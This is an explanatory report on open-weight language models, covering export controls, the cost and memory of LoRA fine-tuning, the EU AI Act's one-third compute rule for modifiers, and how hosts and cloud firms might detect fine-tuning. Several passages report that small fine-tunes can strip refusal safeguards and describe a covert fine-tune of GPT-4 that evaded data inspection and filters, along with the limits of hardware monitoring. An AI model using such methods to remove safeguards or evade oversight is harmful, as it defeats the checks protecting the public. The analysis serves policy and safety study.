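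In a report published on 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American firms already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairmen fear dependence on these models, and hidden differences in behaviour and security that ordinary tests may not detect. They compare the models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying after a House committee warned about it in 2012. Congress later had to pay for its removal. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairmen's warning that removing the models would likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions. They recommend keeping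 the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

A restriction on use makes more sense for this purpose, because it has to bind contractors and utilities, which have reason to obey. But the comparison with Huawei may exaggerate the cost of waiting. Carriers had to replace physical equipment, whereas a company can load another model onto the same machines, even if it then has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing.

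Enforcement would still be difficult. The committees say that much of the use is hard to track. They relied on briefings and answers from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, to learn how those companies used the models. A contractor that hid a customised Qwen model on its own server would be much harder to find, because a quantised or fine-tuned copy no longer matches the original file. A rule of this kind therefore relies on declarations, audits and the threat of losing contracts.

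### Where export law can act

Export law governs what leaves a country or reaches foreigners, and the US government has used it to control closed models but not published ones. An export rule of January 2025, which the next administration dropped that May, covered the weights of the most heavily trained closed models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that it excluded open-weight models. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises the rule because it was part of a system meant to slow China's progress, yet it covered a narrow class of models and left out those that anyone in China could download. The exclusion has a practical logic, however, since a licence can't keep a file from people who already have it.

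The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treated remote access to a hosted model as a controlled release of technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had previously held that using software in the cloud was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. The new reading turns an export rule into a limit on inference that a host can enforce, as the 18-day shutdown showed.

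The shutdown also had drawbacks. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that it helped Chinese developers of open-weight models, which were close in ability and much cheaper, and showed foreign customers that Washington could cut off their access. Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. If both are right, strict limits on hosted models can push users towards open-weight models, which cannot be limited in this way.

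Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. If so, chips are the best candidate, because exporters can still withhold them after a model's weights have reached other countries. Amodei supports chip controls mainly to stop China from training more powerful models, but the same chips also run them. By the figures above, a government that could get only 1,000 GPUs like the B300 could run about 8,000 Kimi K3 agents at once, which is far too few to automate the work of a large country but more than enough for a hacking campaign.

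## Low-rank adaptation and the cost of fine-tuning

Anyone who has a model's weights can change the model as well as run it. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, needs at least eight times as much memory as the weights take up at 16 bits, so many people who can run a large model don't have enough memory to fine-tune it this way. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes most of the need for that extra memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021) so that a company could adapt one large model to many tasks without storing a full copy for each.

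### Two thin matrices beside a large one

Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by such a matrix, W. LoRA leaves W frozen and uses this matrix in its place:

W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is a small number such as 16, and α is a constant that scales the addition. Training changes only B and A.

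Suppose W is 3 by 3 and the rank is 1. B is then a column of three numbers, say 1, 2 and 0, and A is a row of three, say 0.1, 0 and −0.2. Their product has the rows (0.1, 0, −0.2), (0.2, 0, −0.4) and (0, 0, 0). Six trained numbers can therefore change a grid of nine, but every row of the change must be a multiple of the same row. A higher rank adds several such patterns together, which allows more complicated changes.

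The saving grows with the size of the matrix. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67.1 million parameters. At rank 16, B and A together have 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144, or 0.39% as many. If the 70-billion-parameter example model has layers of the same shape as Meta's Llama 3 70B, a rank-16 adapter covering all its layers has about 207 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model, and takes up 0.4 gigabytes.

B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the original until training begins. After training, the user can add B × A into W, which gives a model of the original size and speed. The user can also keep the adapter as a separate file, but it needs the original model to work. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two matrices per layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and got an adapter of 35 megabytes for a model of 350 gigabytes. A hundred adapted versions took up 354 gigabytes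 instead of 35 terabytes.

### The memory saving

Training takes more memory than inference because the software has to store extra numbers for each parameter it changes. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, count 16 bytes per trained parameter with Adam, the standard optimiser (the procedure that decides how far to move each parameter):

- 4 bytes for the parameter itself
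- 4 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients

A frozen parameter needs none of the extras, and the software can store it at inference precision. The table applies this to the example model with the rank-16 adapter.

| Use of the 70-billion-parameter model | Frozen weights | Trained parameters and extras | Total |
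|---|---|---|---|
| Inference at 16 bits | 140 GB | – | 140 GB |
| Inference at 4 bits | 35 GB | – | 35 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 1,120 GB | 1,120 GB |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights | 140 GB | 3 GB | 143 GB |
| LoRA on 4-bit weights | 35 GB | 3 GB | 38 GB |

Full fine-tuning nearly fills the memory of four of the largest GPUs, so in practice it requires a machine with eight. LoRA on 16-bit weights fits on one of those GPUs, and LoRA on 4-bit weights fits on a 48-gigabyte workstation card.

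The last row is QLoRA (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), which stores the frozen weights in 4 bits and converts them to 16 bits for each calculation. The adapter stays at 16 bits, and training can partly correct for the rounding in the frozen weights. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model in 24 hours on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, where ordinary fine-tuning would have needed more than 780 gigabytes. They also trained a 33-billion-parameter model in under 12 hours on a consumer GPU.

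These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results needed for the backward pass, which take up more memory when the machine processes more text at once. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA cut peak memory by about 40% when each GPU processed little text at a time, but by only about 15% when each processed more. Someone short of memory can process less text at once, or recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. For another model of that size, Dettmers and colleagues used recomputation to shrink the largest part of this extra memory from 567 to 18 megabytes per text. The 4-bit base model then took up nearly all the memory, at 5,048 megabytes, compared with 26 for the adapter.

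### The price of a ten-million-token job

Training a model with N parameters takes 6N FLOP per token, 4N of them in the backward pass. Half of the backward pass computes how the error depends on each layer's input, which is needed to pass the error back to earlier layers. The other half computes how the error depends on each parameter. LoRA skips this second calculation for the frozen weights, which reduces the total to about 4N FLOP per token.

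*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines, 2025) counts the multiply-adds needed per token to fine-tune a square weight matrix with d rows. Full fine-tuning takes 3d², and LoRA with rank r takes 2d² + 6dr. With 8,192 rows and rank 16, LoRA takes 67.1% as many as full fine-tuning.

Suppose a company wants the example model to answer customers' letters in the company's own style and has 10,000 good replies of 1,000 tokens each. One pass through these 10 million tokens with LoRA takes 4 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP. That is only enough computation for the model to process 20 million tokens in ordinary use.

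If each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the rate assumed earlier for DeepSeek's H800s, the job takes about two GPU-hours, which costs $4 at $2 per GPU-hour. The company would need two such GPUs to hold the model, so the job would take about an hour.

Commercial figures are higher but still small. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, assumes that an older A100 GPU renting for $1.30 an hour processes 14 million tokens an hour when fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. If throughput falls in proportion to model size, the company's job on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about six GPU-hours and cost $8. Huynh writes for Beam, which rents out GPUs, so the estimate is probably favourable. Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, raised its price for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to $4.10 per million tokens in July 2026. At the same rate per parameter,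 the job would cost about $106. Writing or collecting 10,000 good replies would probably cost much more than any of these.

LoRA saves memory more reliably than it saves computation. In theory, it trains 1.5 times as fast as full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found it 1.33 times as fast, processing 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues found LoRA about 15% slower because the adapter adds many small calculations, though they used a free library that nobody had optimised for speed.

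### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Cheap fine-tuning would matter less if it gave much worse results. Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and two large collections of example answers. The researchers searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every setting. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so someone who reuses the full fine-tuning rate may wrongly conclude that LoRA works badly.

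With small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and reached the same final performance, provided two conditions were met. First, the adapter has to cover all the layers, including the feed-forward layers (or experts), which hold most of a model's parameters. Adapters on only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, did worse even with the same number of trained parameters. Second, the adapter needs enough capacity to hold the information in the training data; without it, learning slows but doesn't stop. Using many examples per update also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the adapter's rank.

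Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* turns the capacity condition into a rough rule that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the answers it learns from. The example adapter has 207 million parameters, about twenty times what the 10-million-token job needs. DeepSeek's distillation set has 4.3 billion tokens, so by this rule an adapter for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student would need a rank of about 512 and would be 13% of the size of the model.

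Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in these findings because Tinker offers only LoRA, but others have since repeated the comparison. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for reproducing the results with its free training library. Baseten (2025), which trains and hosts models for others, tested LoRA on writing up medical consultations. Adapters of rank 8 and above kept up with full fine-tuning on up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind.

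Baseten's later and much larger study is less favorable to LoRA. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four customers' datasets, using 5,000 examples each time. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training 3% to 13% as many parameters. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, it achieved 97% to 100%. These percentages are based on how well a model predicts the example answers. O'Neill and colleagues found that this measure tracks the quality of a model's own answers only within a single model and recipe.

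*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews other evidence of a small gap. In some early reports of a tie, researchers chose the best version of each model using the same data on which they reported its score. When researchers used separate data for selection and scoring and repeated each run 10 to 20 times, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. One or two points might matter to a company choosing a method, but for the question of whether outsiders can change a released model, a cheap method that gets 98% of the improvement is nearly as important as one that gets all of it.

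### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

In supervised fine-tuning, each token of an example answer carries roughly one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. In reinforcement learning, the only information is the reward at the end of each attempt, so with the usual methods an attempt supplies about one bit, regardless of its length.

Thinking Machines calculated that training on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, provided at most 320,000 bits of information, or one per attempt. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest ordinary kind, has 3 million parameters for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per parameter, so even this adapter has ample room for that information. In the experiments, it did as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines also counted 5.3 million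 attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, multiplies fixed patterns by a handful of trained numbers and shares those numbers across the layers. They trained a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion parameters on primary-school word problems. Changing 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, raised its score from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% with supervised training.

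That starting score may overstate what the model learned. In the same researchers' second experiment, which used a different set-up, the model solved 88% of the word problems before fine-tuning. The harder tests in that experiment are better evidence. Across six mathematics tests, the model averaged 40.3% before fine-tuning, 50.1% after training 13 parameters and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. Training 196 parameters raised the average to 53.2%, which is 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Even 196 parameters can't contain much mathematics, so the training must mostly have made the model use abilities it already had. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

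Reinforcement learning still takes a lot of computation with a small adapter, however, because the model has to generate all the attempts. If each of the 320,000 attempts were 1,000 tokens long, generating them with the 70-billion-parameter model and then training on them would take about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is almost fifty times the computation for the letter-writing job, though it would still cost only a few hundred dollars at the same rate.

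### The same score from a different model

Two models with equal scores on a task can differ in other ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the models' weight matrices. A matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and a standard calculation ranks those directions by strength. Full fine-tuning left the ten strongest directions in each matrix almost unchanged. LoRA often added new strong directions almost unrelated to any of the originals, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call "intruder dimensions".

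The intruders seem to cause forgetting without contributing much to the new skill. In a Llama 2 model that had learned mathematics through LoRA, the researchers reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Accuracy in mathematics fell by only 0.1%, but the damage to the model's general ability to predict text fell by a third. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased that damage.

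After training on a single task, a LoRA model usually still forgets less than a fully fine-tuned one. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 on programming questions and then tested it on common sense and general science. The fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% and a rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%, although the LoRA model had also learned less programming. Shuttleworth and colleagues found the same pattern in models that had learned the new task equally well, but LoRA forgot more when the learning rate was high. They also trained a small model, RoBERTa, on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA adapter before starting the next task. Each task added its own intruders, and performance on the earlier tasks dropped faster than with full fine-tuning.

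These experiments used small models from 2019 and 2023, so the size of the effect on current models is uncertain. The results are compatible with those of Thinking Machines, which measured how well the models learned the new material. Someone making one narrow change can largely ignore the side effects, but anyone building a much-altered general model in many stages would have to keep the adapters separate or pay for full fine-tuning to limit them.

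### From running a model to fine-tuning it

LoRA still requires the whole base model to be in memory. For the example model, it adds about 3 gigabytes to the 140 or 35 needed for inference, plus room for activations. Fine-tuning a model therefore takes only a little more memory than running it, so people who can't run it on their own hardware can't fine-tune it there either.

Small models can be fine-tuned on a single gaming card. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits leaves about 10 gigabytes free on a 24-gigabyte card, enough for an adapter and some activations. If the card performs 5 × 10^13 useful operations per second, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes about six hours.

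Kimi K3 is a harder test. Its weights leave about 740 gigabytes of memory free on a machine with eight B300s, and an adapter for a mixture-of-experts model can be very large because every expert needs its own pair of thin matrices. O'Neill and colleagues' rank-64 adapters had 8.4% as many parameters as a 30-billion-parameter model and 11.2% as many as an 80-billion-parameter one. Even at 4.2%, Kimi K3's adapter would have about 118 billion parameters and need 1.9 terabytes during training, more than the model itself.

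Thinking Machines avoids this by dividing the rank by the number of experts that each token uses. Kimi K3 uses 16, so a nominal rank of 64 becomes 4 for each expert, and the memory for training the adapter falls to about 120 gigabytes. That fits on the machine, though long texts might require a second one. Full fine-tuning would need 16 bytes for each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 45 terabytes. That would fill about 156 of the same GPUs, or at least twenty machines, before counting activations.

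Fine-tuning also takes little computation, because only 104 billion parameters are active for each token. Training on ten million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. If the eight GPUs achieved only a tenth of the rate assumed above, the job would take about three and a half hours. It would cost about $200 at Spheron's price, which anyone who can afford to run Kimi K3 for a day can afford.

A lack of software and skill probably stops more people from fine-tuning Kimi K3 privately than the cost of renting GPUs does. Private fine-tuning requires training code that supports the model and can divide it across many GPUs. Huynh thinks the main reason to pay Tinker for the largest models is that it coordinates the machines and recovers from their failures. Doing this privately gets easier whenever someone publishes working code.

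People with slow private equipment face a different obstacle, which is time. A server that runs Kimi K3 from ordinary memory might write 100,000 tokens in a night, which takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. The 10-million-token training job takes 200 times as much computation. It would take less than 200 nights, because training can process many tokens each time it reads the weights, but at 10^13 useful operations per second it would still take about five days.

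The second half of the claim has an important exception, because a host can fine-tune a model for people who could never hold it on their own hardware. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that the fine-tuning service Tinker had opened to everyone and added Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. According to Huynh, Tinker charged $4.84 per million training tokens for the later Kimi K2.6 from July 2026, slightly less than the $5.49 it charged per million output tokens. Fireworks' *Make Kimi K3 Yours* announced a private preview of the same kind of service for Kimi K3. Fireworks estimates that a small reinforcement learning run with 860,000 training tokens costs about $65, including the cost of generating the model's own attempts. The same money would buy about 4.3 million output tokens from Kimi K3 at Fireworks' price of $15 per million.

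A company that hosts fine-tuning holds the training examples on its own computers and can refuse a job. Tinker's customers can export their adapters and use them elsewhere, but the adapters work only with a copy of the base model. Someone who wants to use a fine-tuned model without being observed is therefore still limited by the hardware needed to run it.

That limit applies to each user, but the training has to happen only once. If one person with the necessary skill and hardware publishes an adapter, anyone who can run the base model can add it without training data or training code. An adapter file of less than a gigabyte is also much easier to share than the model it modifies.

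### New behaviour and new knowledge

Cheap fine-tuning has so far mostly changed how a model uses what it already knows. Fireworks recommends LoRA for tone, format, the use of software tools and similar behaviour, and gives two small examples with Kimi K3, which already knew how to add and read a grid. In one, the model had to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It began with about 80% of the available reward and came close to a perfect score within about ten training steps. In the other, it had to cross a grid one move at a time without falling into a hole, and its success rate rose from half of its attempts to almost all of them.

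When fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, the quality of the examples matters more than their number. Dettmers and colleagues found that 9,000 example conversations produced a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from another collection. Declining harmful requests is also a behaviour, so fine-tuning can remove it at similarly low cost, even if the developer would not want that.

Teaching a model a large body of new material is harder. Biderman and colleagues trained some copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary code or mathematical web pages, and others on a much smaller set of questions with answers. The table gives the highest percentage of test problems solved after each kind of training.

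| Training material | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | Programming | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | Word problems | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens | Programming | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics questions and answers, 103 million tokens | Word problems | 64.2 | 63.4 |

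LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning on the questions and answers but fell well behind on the raw text. With all 20 billion tokens of code, it did about as well as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion. The capacity rule predicts this pattern, since a rank-256 adapter for this model has about 640 million parameters, which is more than the number of tokens in either set of questions but only about 3% of 20 billion. The rule is not exact, because a rank-64 adapter scored only 41.7% on the programming questions, even though its roughly 160 million parameters should have been enough.

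The questions also raised the test scores far more than the raw text did, because they resemble the tests. Part of what the model learned from them was how to apply its existing knowledge to such problems. Llama 2's pretraining data included code and mathematics, so a subject absent from that data would be a harder test than either.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 3,000 times the computation for the letter-writing job but only about a 750th of the computation for pretraining. At the same $2 an hour, it would cost about $12,000, compared with $4 for the letter-writing job. That is too much for most hobbyists but affordable for a small firm. Getting enough text may be harder than paying for the computation. Public code and mathematics easily supply 20 billion tokens, but a narrow specialist subject may not have that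 much writing in total, and some of the most dangerous technical knowledge is not public.

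## Rules and checks aimed at fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can be hard to control even though it happens less often than inference. A company that customises a model may train it once and then run it millions of times, but anyone who wants to stop a harmful modification has to catch the one training job that produces it, which may take only an hour on two rented GPUs.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As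 a rough guide, a change counts as significant if it used more than a third of the computation that trained the original.

The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of full enforcement, including fines. The rule appears unchanged, since the Commission repeats it in a separate online FAQ about the Act, and none of the July 2026 amendments listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concerns people who modify models.

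Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter example model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The table compares this threshold with the compute for three fine-tuning jobs from the discussion of LoRA.

| Change to the example model | FLOP | Distance below the line |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on 10 million tokens of customer letters | 2.8 × 10^18 | 750,000 times |
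| Reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems | 1.3 × 10^20 | 16,000 times |
| Full fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of new material | 8.4 × 10^21 | 250 times |

To reach the compute threshold with full fine-tuning, a company would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third of the 15 trillion used in the original training. With LoRA, which takes about 4N FLOP per token instead of 6N, where N is the number of parameters, it would need 7.5 trillion. Either job would cost about $2.9 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

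The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training a small model takes less computation than training a large one on the same amount of data. It acknowledges that few modifications may exceed the threshold today and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* describes a much stricter earlier draft, with a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP that the 20-billion-token job would have exceeded.

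If a modifier can't reasonably find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the European Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The example model falls below 10^25, so unless the Commission had designated it as a systemic risk, its fallback threshold would be 3.3 × 10^22, which is 63 times lower than the ordinary one. Full fine-tuning on 80 billion tokens would cross this threshold, but the LoRA job would still be about 12,000 times too small to reach it. A developer that keeps its training computation secret can therefore make the rule stricter for its customers. In practice, anyone who knows the number of parameters and training tokens can estimate the original model's training computation with the 6N rule.

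A modifier who exceeds the threshold must document the change, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. The safety duties apply only if the original model posed systemic risk. The modifier must then notify the Commission, test the new model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The draft also had a test for modifications that took a model's total computation past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. Hacker and Holweg supported this test in *The regulation of fine-tuning* because it would stop companies from avoiding the safety duties by dividing development among themselves. The final criterion for modifiers leaves it out. A company could add 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to another company's model that was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would exceed 10^25 FLOP, but the modification would use less than a third of the original model's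 training computation.

### Small changes with large effects

The one-third rule uses computation to measure how much a model has changed, but computation is a very poor measure of changes to safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to that year's *International AI Safety Report*, report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make open-weight models resist harmful modification. Even if each example were 1,000 tokens long, this fine-tuning would use only one 75-millionth of the computation needed to reach the EU's threshold for the example model.

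The amount of training computation is also an unreliable sign of new abilities. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research by Davidson and colleagues that measured improvements to finished models by how much extra training computation would produce the same gain. Most improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Some gains came from better prompts or from software built around the model, which use no training computation.

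Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third compute threshold and adding a short, structured check of what could go wrong, which they call consequence scanning. If the check revealed a major risk, the modifier would become a provider, however little computation the change took. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. They also considered treating every fine-tune as a substantial modification until full tests showed otherwise, but thought many smaller companies would lack the means to run those tests.

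The proposal identifies risky changes better than measuring computation does, but it is less predictable because two companies could judge the same dataset differently. The main advantage of the Commission's rule is that a company can calculate its FLOP in advance and know whether the rule applies. The proposal also relies on companies that modify models to report risks they have a financial reason to overlook.

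A law can instead prohibit a particular purpose. The EU's July 2026 amendments ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mayer Brown reports that providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban has no compute threshold, so it can cover a system modified with very little compute. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A purpose-based ban works less well for a model with both harmless and harmful uses, such as one that has become better at finding software vulnerabilities.

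### Should downstream developers have duties?

Williams and colleagues call anyone who modifies someone else's model a "downstream developer". The main argument for giving these developers duties is that they can undo safeguards the law requires of the original developer. The original developer also can't foresee every modification, so some risks will go unexamined unless the downstream developer looks for them. Downstream developers who have the weights may also be better able to find and fix problems than those who fine-tune through a hosted service.

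One argument against rules on fine-tuning is the number of models and developers involved. By early 2025, Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and customising OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Developers who modify models range from students to multinational companies, and a rule that suits a bank could stop a student from publishing anything. Many of them also know little about how the original developer trained the model. Williams and colleagues also found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm.

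One proposal combines voluntary guidance for everyone with duties on original developers to reduce the risks of later modification. It would add duties on downstream developers only where their changes could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for hosted models, whose owners can restrict what customers change. The developer of an open-weight model loses that power on publication and can reduce the risks of modification only by acting before release. The condition for regulating downstream developers is therefore much easier to meet if a published model is capable enough to be dangerous.

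The most practical rule would require companies to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Qi and colleagues in which training on harmless, commonly used datasets accidentally weakened safeguards. An honest company might never notice this, because it would normally test only the task it cared about. Testing takes little computation. Generating 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each with the company's adapted model would take 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, a twentieth of the letter-writing job. Most of the work would be choosing the questions and judging the answers, and a regulator could reduce it by publishing a standard set of questions.

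Liability could support this duty without requiring a regulator to inspect every model. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may have to compensate people harmed by defects. They recommend testing both the base model and the modified one, so that a court can tell which company introduced a defect.

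Both measures influence companies that have customers and a reputation. Someone who removes safeguards on purpose won't report it, so a regulator would need some other way to find out.

### Who can see a fine-tuning job

A hosted fine-tuning service has the training examples and the customer's account details, and it can test the finished model before handing it over. It can also refuse the job, so it is better placed to prevent misuse than a host that sees only individual requests.

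Inspecting the training examples is not enough. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service so that it acted on harmful instructions. The method evaded both inspection of the training data and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Data inspection would also miss the accidental damage that Qi and colleagues found, because the data was harmless. Testing the finished model addresses accidents more directly, but a customer who wants to deceive the host can try to make the model pass those tests too.

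A fine-tuning service that keeps the modified weights can continue to monitor the model and withdraw it when problems appear. If the service lets the customer export an adapter, as Tinker does, its last chance to check the model is before export. Control of the weights may also determine who is legally responsible. The European Commission says this control may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer has modified a model.

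A cloud company that rents out chips sees much less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what these companies already record for billing and fraud detection: the type and number of chips, the hours used, how the chips are connected, the power they draw and the data they send over the network. From these records, a company can at best work out that some training took place, but not what the training examples contain.

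Nobody else can see fine-tuning done on a user's own machine. An electricity company couldn't distinguish six hours of it on a gaming card from an evening of video games. The EU's provider duties would not normally apply to this user, even if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the original model's training compute, because those duties cover models placed on the market. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market only if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights.

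### Telling training from inference

A cloud company that wanted to detect training without reading its customers' data could look at memory, communication and timing. All three differ between training and inference because inference needs only a forward pass, while training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update, and the chips have to combine their gradients before each update.

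As the comparison with LoRA showed, full training uses far more memory than inference. Its memory use also rises during each forward pass, as intermediate results accumulate, and falls during the backward pass. Memory use during inference depends mainly on the number of active users and the length of their texts.

When training runs on many machines, they have to exchange gradients after each batch, which produces regular bursts of network traffic. Machines that run inference for separate users don't exchange gradients, although the GPUs within each machine still communicate when they share a model.

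A training run also repeats the same cycle at nearly full power, day and night, until it finishes. A chatbot's workload rises and falls with the number of people using it, and its chips often wait for data from memory while they produce one token at a time.

The table applies these signals to the example model, under the assumptions that each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and each gradient takes up 4 bytes.

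| Signal | Pretraining | LoRA on 10 million tokens | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | 4,000 GPUs for about 46 days | 2 GPUs for an hour | Any number of GPUs for any time |
| Memory per copy of the model | 1,120 GB plus intermediate results | 143 GB plus intermediate results | 140 GB plus the users' caches |
| Gradients per update | 280 GB | 0.8 GB | None |
| Timing | The same cycle for weeks | The same cycle for an hour | Usually follows demand |

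Pretraining stands out in every row. The LoRA job uses almost the same amount of memory as inference, and because it fits on one machine, it sends no gradients over the network. Its regular cycle is still a clue, but a customer running inference on a large batch of documents also keeps the chips busy at a steady rate. Reinforcement learning is even harder to classify because it alternates between generating answers, which is inference, and learning from them.

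Published tests don't show that anyone can reliably distinguish training from inference. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network traffic and chip activity distinguished AI training from other kinds of computing with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but the task did not include telling training from inference. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their workloads, and accuracy falls when customers spread training over several providers.

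A classifier that detects fine-tuning would produce many false alarms even if it were 95% accurate. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 short jobs a day, of which 100 are fine-tuning, and its classifier correctly identifies 95% of each kind. It would flag 95 of the fine-tuning jobs and 495 of the others, so about five in every six flags would be wrong. Most of the correct flags would be for lawful work, such as training a model to answer letters.

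Counting computation doesn't single out small fine-tuning jobs. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. With the EU's threshold for modifying the example model, a warning at 1% would come after about 15,000 GPU-hours, while the LoRA job takes two. A warning set low enough to flag that job would also flag nearly every customer.

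Meters built into chips would have the same limitation. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but Ansari considers them weak against a dishonest user because Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even a tamper-proof meter would record 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP for the LoRA job, the same as for reading 20 million tokens.

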